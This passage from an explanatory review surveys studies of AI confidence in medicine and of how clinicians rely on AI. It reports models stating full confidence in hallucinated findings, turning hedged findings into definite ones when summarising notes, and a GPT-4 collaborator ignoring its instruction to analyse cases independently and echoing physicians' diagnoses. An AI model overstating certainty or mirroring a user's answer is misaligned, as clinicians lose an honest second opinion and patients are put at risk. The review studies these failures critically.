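Results for medical images are generally worse. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested open models on three sets of image questions and found that all the models were overconfident, with no improvement in larger ones. On chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reported calibration errors of 0.113 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained hallucinations, such as invented findings.

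A model can be well calibrated for its type and still not show which patients are difficult. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini on 78 cases that patients had photographed themselves. The models rated their confidence from one to five, the same scale used by the dermatologists who had reviewed the photographs. The models' ratings were too high and almost unrelated to how difficult the cases were. The researchers judged the models by their agreement with other dermatologists, not by biopsies or later outcomes, so some answers counted as wrong may have been correct. They also favoured difficult cases when selecting the sample, which makes a link between confidence and difficulty harder to detect.

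A model's confidence may be least useful on hard questions, where doctors need it most. On the hardest set of image questions in *Just how sure are you?*, the two models were right about 20% to 24% of the time without special training. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was between 0.47 and 0.52 for every method the researchers tried, no better than chance.

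### Training a model to express doubt

Developers can train models to give more useful confidence figures. *Just how sure are you?* describes a method in which a model answers each training question ten times, then learns to state a confidence close to the share of answers that were right. The training also uses versions of the question with a black image or different wrong options. If replacing the image with a black one makes the model less accurate, training lowers its stated confidence by a similar amount.

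Training MedGemma to recognise its mistakes raised its AUROC from 0.628 to 0.926 on questions like those it was trained on. On a different set, the AUROC rose only from 0.533 to 0.640, and on the hardest set it barely changed. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that a model trained this way on one kind of scan would recognise its mistakes on another.

Training can also improve confidence labels on written diagnoses. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) compared two training methods by running each resulting model five times on 50 cases. With the new method, the share of all answers that were wrong but labelled "high confidence" fell from 17.4% to 3.1%. Even so, only 82.2% of the answers with that label were right. These figures imply that the model gave the label to only about one answer in six, so some of the improvement may come from using the label sparingly.

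None of these medical studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The closest evidence is from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Luis Sánchez, 2026), which tested models on financial documents. On simple questions about charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro only 84.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol but stated an average confidence of only 89%. The same percentage can therefore mean different things from different models, even recent ones, and a clinician who changes systems may have to relearn how to interpret it. Reading charts is very different from diagnosing patients, so these figures don't show how well the models would recognise a wrong diagnosis.

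### Doubt that disappears in the wording

A reliable confidence figure may become less useful when a model puts it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as cancer, floods and severe drug reactions. For each set, the model chose one of seven phrases to describe how likely the event was, and another to describe how certain the estimate was. The researchers scored the choices from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to models that used stronger phrases as the underlying values rose.

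GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Giving them summary figures for each set, rather than having them work these out, did not help. In a hospital, such a model might correctly call a heart attack "likely" but use the same words to describe a firm estimate and a shaky one.

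The test probably exaggerates the problem. Even in the vaguest sets, the estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so the strongest phrases for uncertainty never quite fitted. Models also lost points for leaving phrases unused. Measuring uncertainty by the spread of the estimates raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

Hedges can also disappear when a model rewrites a clinician's notes. A radiologist might write that a scan "cannot exclude" aortic dissection, but the next doctor may see only a model's summary. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested this with 1,200 extracts from hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, summarised each extract for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient.

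| | Basic instructions | Instructions to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Findings still mentioned | 33–55% | 37–68% |
| Of these, original level of certainty kept | 34–46% | 43–63% |
| Of these, turned into a definite statement | 38–45% | 24–40% |

The ranges cover all three models and both tasks. When models changed how certain a finding sounded, they nearly always made it sound more certain. Instructions helped, particularly with summaries for clinicians, but even in the best result, more than a third of the retained findings no longer had their original level of certainty.

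These percentages include firm denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", as well as hedges. Firm denials made up about 35% of the labelled phrases. The researchers identified phrases with automatic rules that human reviewers judged 82% accurate, and they measured changes to the text, not the effect of those changes on clinicians. Still, if a rewritten note leaves out a colleague's doubts, a doctor who reads it may never learn of them, and another model that uses the note to suggest a diagnosis cannot report them.

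### When clinicians see a confident mistake

Clinicians may accept wrong answers even when the system displays its uncertainty. In a small study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, August 2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells, each with a prediction and an uncertainty score. The system was an image classifier, not a language model. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with these wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

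The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. But they chose the examples so that three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores. Being misled by a low score is a different problem from ignoring a high one, and the published total doesn't separate the two. The study also had no group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores made experts more or less likely to accept wrong predictions.

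The experts then saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the image that had contributed to the uncertainty. A high uncertainty score on a wrong prediction tended to reduce their confidence in the prediction, while a low score had a mixed effect. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong prediction because the highlighted areas matched the parts they were unsure about themselves, which they seem to have taken as a sign that the system was sound.

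A system can withhold a doubtful prediction instead of showing it with a warning. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians, using patients with acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in their 2023 trial. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each present, and chose treatments. They assessed three patients without AI, then six with predictions from a model that was not a language model. Half the clinicians saw every prediction. For the other half, the system hid predictions that were likely to mislead them and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

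The main results concern only these misleading predictions, which were right about 10% of the time:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic judgements | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but only by preventing false alarms. Clinicians still missed about as many conditions as when they saw the wrong predictions. Compared with no AI, missed diagnoses rose 18% in relative terms, which could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose 35%, a statistically significant increase. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may have affected these comparisons.

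Clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making clinicians confirm, before continuing, that the message did not indicate whether the condition was present. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the condition whose prediction was hidden. If a system showed scores for heart attack and pulmonary embolism but withheld its score for aortic dissection, a doctor might think less about dissection than they would without the system.

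This was also close to a best case for withholding predictions, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses when they chose which predictions to hide. They included a small share of deliberate mistakes so the selection wasn't perfect. A real system would have to use its own confidence to decide what to hide. On the exam questions used by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, hiding every GPT-4o answer with a stated confidence below 80% would still have left about five of every six wrong answers visible to clinicians.

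## Whether the reader's expertise and the order of steps decide the effect

When a model states a wrong diagnosis confidently, its wording gives the clinician no warning of the mistake. An experienced emergency doctor may know that unequal blood pressures in the two arms suggest aortic dissection, while a trainee may accept the model's claim that narrowed arteries explain them. The order of steps could matter too. A doctor who reads the model's diagnosis of "acute heart attack" first may never think of an alternative, while one who has already written "aortic dissection" would have to abandon that diagnosis to accept the model's.

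Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether expertise and the order of steps matter with 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in August 2026. The revised abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, gives the same numbers of lay people and physicians, and Columbia University reports the same main results for lay people. The detailed figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

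### How lay people and physicians responded

The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier was right about ten of them and wrong about two. In a harder task, the physicians saw 12 photographs of various skin diseases, without any patient history, and typed as many as three diagnoses for each. The classifier was right in about 9.5 of the 12 cases on average.

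Participants saw the classifier's prediction with one of four additions: its confidence, a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a rationale. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, wrote the rationales but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers gave it the photograph and the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and told it to justify that answer. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which excluded doubts and alternatives. They acknowledge that this may have made the rationales sound more confident.

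Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to a human-first or an AI-first order. The changes in accuracy below can come only from the human-first groups, because the AI-first groups gave no answer before seeing a prediction.

| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians' top diagnosis, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +25.8 points |
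| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Rationales made the lay people follow the AI more closely whether it was right or wrong. They had only two options, so any drop in their accuracy when the AI was wrong was a net shift to its wrong answer. That drop was 6.5 points larger with rationales than with the plain prediction, though this difference alone could be due to chance (p = 0.108). The gap between the effects of right and wrong predictions was 34.5 points with rationales and 23.2 without them, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.032).

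Because the AI was usually right, rationales also produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the plain prediction. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, rationales would still raise average accuracy more than the plain prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, but they would also lead people to accept more of its mistakes.

Lay people did not seem to judge the quality of the rationales they read. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, poorly rated rationales helped lay people more than poorly rated heat maps or similar images did. Xu and colleagues say that the rationales rarely invented features but often relied on ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the rationale was that its two halves did not match.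 The rationale that attributes the man's unequal blood pressures to narrowed arteries relies on an ambiguous feature in much the same way.

The physicians' results were very different. Their top diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and the AI's predictions raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors.

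Rationales gave the physicians the smallest gain, 8.1 points less than the plain prediction (95% confidence interval, 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more). Clinicians did perform best on average when they saw only a prediction, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the experiment was too small to establish that rationales help physicians less than a plain prediction does.

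### What happened to confidence

Physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 3.5 points when they saw rationales and by 1.8 points when they saw the plain prediction. Rationales came with the largest rise in confidence and the smallest rise in accuracy, but neither difference from the plain prediction was statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues found that among physicians who read rationales, the more confident ones also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49). Without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08). The researchers see the stronger link as a benefit. It could make doctors more likely to double-check their wrong diagnoses. The researchers report that the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, but among lay people, rationales for wrong predictions weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

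The result for physicians comes from a small sample. The published correlation and p-value imply about 26 physicians, if each point in the analysis is one physician. The evidence about wrong predictions is weaker still, because each physician saw only two or three such cases and most physicians got nearly all of them wrong.

The study also had no group that saw a prediction without a confidence figure or an explanation, so it can't show whether the confidence figure made either group more careful.

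### Did the physicians resist the AI's mistakes?

The physicians had little accuracy to lose. If their unaided accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong was close to their average of about 11.5%, abandoning every correct diagnosis would have lowered it by only 11.5 points, about half the drop among lay people who saw rationales.

A fairer comparison uses the share of correct answers that each group lost. Lay people who read rationales dropped 21.1 points from an unaided accuracy of about 70%, losing roughly three in ten of their correct answers. The same rate of loss would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by only about 3.5 points, which could easily go undetected in a study of this size. When the AI was wrong, the confidence interval for the difference between rationales and the plain prediction ran from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better, which includes almost the whole range of possible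 harm.

According to one supplementary note, physicians' performance dropped when the AI gave wrong advice, which seems to contradict the main conclusion. But the note's figure of 34.9 points is the difference between the change in accuracy with wrong predictions and the change with right ones, and it comes mostly from how much the right predictions helped.

Accuracy also does not capture switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. If a photograph shows cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can resemble eczema, a physician who first answers psoriasis and then accepts the AI's diagnosis of eczema scores zero both times.

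The preprint doesn't report how often physicians wrote down the AI's wrong diagnosis, which researchers need to know to test whether physicians resist the AI's errors. It does include cases in which physicians followed a wrong prediction.

The size of the accuracy gain also suggests, indirectly, that physicians relied heavily on the predictions. Without AI, one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1% of cases, and predictions raised this by 43.5 percentage points. If nearly all of that gain came from cases where the AI was right, accuracy in those cases rose by about 55 points. Physicians therefore often wrote down a diagnosis they hadn't thought of themselves. They would have needed some way to recognise wrong predictions in order to leave them out, and most had no correct diagnosis of their own to compare them with.

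This is a problem for Xu's explanation in Zewe's article, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. The physicians in this study were looking at unfamiliar photographs, and the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong, so the explanation may fit a cardiologist reading an ECG better than it fits them. They had practiced for an average of six years, but little of that time may have involved these diseases. The tables for physicians include an under-18 age group, so at least one participant's details must be wrong.

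The researchers say they will share participants' answers with other scientists, who could then count how often physicians wrote the AI's wrong diagnosis. The first answers in the human-first groups would show how often physicians chose the same wrong diagnosis without help.

### What "deferential" means

Xu and colleagues used another measure of reliance, which classified participants instead of answers. A participant was "deferential" if their final answer was wrong in every case where the AI was wrong, and "non-deferential" if they got at least one of those cases right.

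This definition depends on two wrong AI predictions for each lay person and about 2.5 for each physician, and it can label people as deferential when they ignored the AI. A lay person with 70% accuracy who ignored the AI would still miss both relevant photographs about 9% of the time. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored it would miss two relevant cases about 78% of the time and three about 69% of the time. The measure is therefore reasonable for the lay task but poor for the physicians' task, where missing every relevant case was normal. It also counts a physician who copied one wrong prediction but got another case right as non-deferential.

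The definition also affects the finding that people who defer tend to be weaker diagnosticians. Without AI, deferential physicians were 19.4 points less accurate than the others. Some of this gap would appear even if nobody had followed the AI, because physicians who knew more would be more likely to get one of the relevant cases right and so avoid being labeled deferential. The same is true of the smaller gap among lay people. Without AI, deferential lay people scored 65.8% and the others scored 72.5%.

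### Students, trainees and specialists

Medical students are the most useful comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (2.2 to 12.4).

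Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects people from following bad advice. They may be right, but a difference in knowledge could produce the same gap even if both groups relied on the advice equally. Suppose that students were right in 8% of cases without help, physicians were right in 11.5%, and everyone ignored two wrong predictions. The definition would still label 85% of students and 78% of physicians as deferential, a gap of about 6 points. The adjustment for knowledge of skin disease helps, but it separates people into only two broad groups.

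According to Columbia University's article, resilience increased directly with clinical experience, but the preprint's estimates don't show a steady increase. Compared with participants who had one to three years' experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16.4 percentage points less likely to be deferential, while those with more than 20 years were only 3.1 points less likely, with a very wide margin of error. Each extra point on a test of three short reasoning puzzles was also associated with a 4.4-percentage-point drop in the share of deferential participants, so deference differed more between the lowest and highest scorers than between students and physicians.

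The experiment by Khanna and colleagues gives better evidence that explanations can mislead students, because many of its participants started with the right diagnosis, so their accuracy could fall a lot. But it included no experienced physicians for comparison.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared trainees with fully trained clinicians. The 21 participants read real children's records, sometimes with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested whether the child had autism. The software was not a chatbot, and it gave its suggestion before the clinician decided.

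| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees' accuracy | 68.75% | 0% |
| Trained clinicians' accuracy | 56.25% | 66.67% |

Since the diagnosis was either autism or not, the trainees accepted every wrong suggestion they saw. But the published percentages imply that the large difference between the groups is based on four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The study also doesn't report how each group did on those cases without the software. Confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong, so the trainees' confidence would not have revealed their mistakes.

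Expertise in the exact task may matter more than general experience. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when the AI also explained them. The gain was statistically significant, but 20 dermatologists got worse and 22 stayed the same, while 34 improved. Dermatologists already know which features of a mole suggest cancer, so they may be able to check an explanation that a family doctor would have to trust. These averages don't show whether the dermatologists rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions when it explained them.

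Specialist knowledge clearly doesn't make people immune, as the studies of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues showed.

### When the AI answers first

Many researchers recommend that clinicians make a diagnosis before they see the AI's. They worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who sees "Acute heart attack" before examining a man with chest pain may look for signs of a heart attack and never compare the blood pressure in his two arms to check for an aortic dissection.

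In the AI-first groups, Xu and colleagues showed participants the photograph and the prediction together. After participants answered, the researchers hid the prediction and asked them to reconsider. This gave everyone two attempts, so the human-first groups did not benefit simply from having more time to think.

Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders. Lay people scored 0.5 points higher in the human-first groups than in the AI-first groups, and physicians scored 2.0 points lower. Both differences were well within chance. Accuracy also changed little when the AI-first groups reconsidered without the prediction on the screen, rising by 0.2 points among lay people and 2.3 points among physicians. Neither rise was statistically significant. Participants had already seen the AI's answer by then, so it could still influence them.

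The researchers' main evidence for anchoring was the share of participants who were deferential. Among physicians who read rationales, this share was 19.0 percentage points higher in the AI-first group than in the human-first group, the largest increase for any display. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups averaging about 19 people, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Adjusting for differences between participants reduced it to 12.1 points.

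| Display | Increase in deferential physicians when the AI came first, after adjustment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | −0.2 points | −17.3 to 16.8 |
| Similar images | +9.0 | −12.5 to 30.5 |
| Heat map | +9.9 | −5.2 to 25.1 |
| Rationale | +12.1 | −4.4 to 28.6 |

The pattern fits the idea that an explanation strengthens the first impression, because the order made no difference when physicians saw only a prediction and its confidence. But all four results could be due to chance, and so could the difference between rationales and the plain prediction. The measure is also unreliable for physicians, because many of them could have been labelled deferential without following the AI.

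The preprint is inconsistent about how strong this evidence is. Its discussion calls the result clear evidence for a human-first order, but its supplement says the order made no significant difference to physicians' deference. The abstract of the published version says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Columbia University's article is much less cautious and says physicians who saw the AI first became noticeably more likely to defer to it.

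### When the clinician's answer influences the model

Xu and colleagues used a classifier whose only input was the photograph, so a physician's first answer could not affect its prediction. A language model can also take the doctor's written answer as input, so that answer can affect its output. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders, doctor first and model first, using a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to work with clinicians on a diagnosis.

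Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. Just over half were residents, who are still in specialist training. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group gave the model the case and saw its ranked diagnoses, reasons and suggested next steps before writing their own answers. The 43 in the AI-second group answered first, using ordinary medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently before producing a table showing where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. Physicians in the AI-first group could also ask for this comparison.

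Physicians scored an average of 75% before they saw the model's analysis, 82% when they saw it after making their own assessment, and 85% when they saw it first. The model alone scored 87%. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Physicians' years of experience had no significant effect on the scores.

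These overall scores included points for supporting and opposing evidence as well as for diagnoses. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (1.1 to 16). Anchoring would produce this advantage if the model were usually right. Everett and colleagues do not separately report results for the cases in which the model was wrong, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians who saw the AI first also accepted more of its mistakes.

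In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after physicians saw the model's analysis and fell in 12, mostly by one point out of four. The drops suggest that the model sometimes did harm, but a physician could lose that point by choosing a worse test while keeping the right diagnosis.

The physicians did not accept everything they read. One who saw the AI's output first noticed that the model had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever, although the usual threshold is 100.4°F. The model corrected the statement when the physician objected. The error was easy to check because the temperature was in the vignette.

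The most important finding about order is that the model's diagnoses matched a physician's more often when it received the physician's answers first. Everett and colleagues compared the model's diagnoses with physicians' first answers in 29 cases from each group. When the model had received the physician's answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician who had worked on the same vignette in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The model did not reliably follow clear instructions to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's.

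Having the doctor diagnose first can therefore weaken the second opinion it is supposed to protect, because the model may repeat the doctor's own diagnosis. Some of the agreement in the table may come from this repetition. In both groups, at least 96% of physicians said the model's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. In the AI-second group, some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own ideas repeated.

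This influence also makes the lower scores in the AI-second group harder to interpret. Physicians may have stuck to their first answers, or the model may have given them less useful advice because its input included those answers. In 10% of AI-second cases, the model also failed to produce the table comparing the two analyses, which was designed to draw attention to disagreements.

Developers could avoid much of this problem by having the model analyse the case in a separate session and hiding the result until the doctor has answered. Zewe describes a related proposal, in which the user gives a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. For the man with chest pain, the AI could suggest aortic dissection to a doctor who has written "heart attack". But a doctor who had correctly written "aortic dissection" would also see alternatives, and might switch to a wrong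 one.

Clinicians who make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can still abandon it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians always answered first, yet they often gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one.
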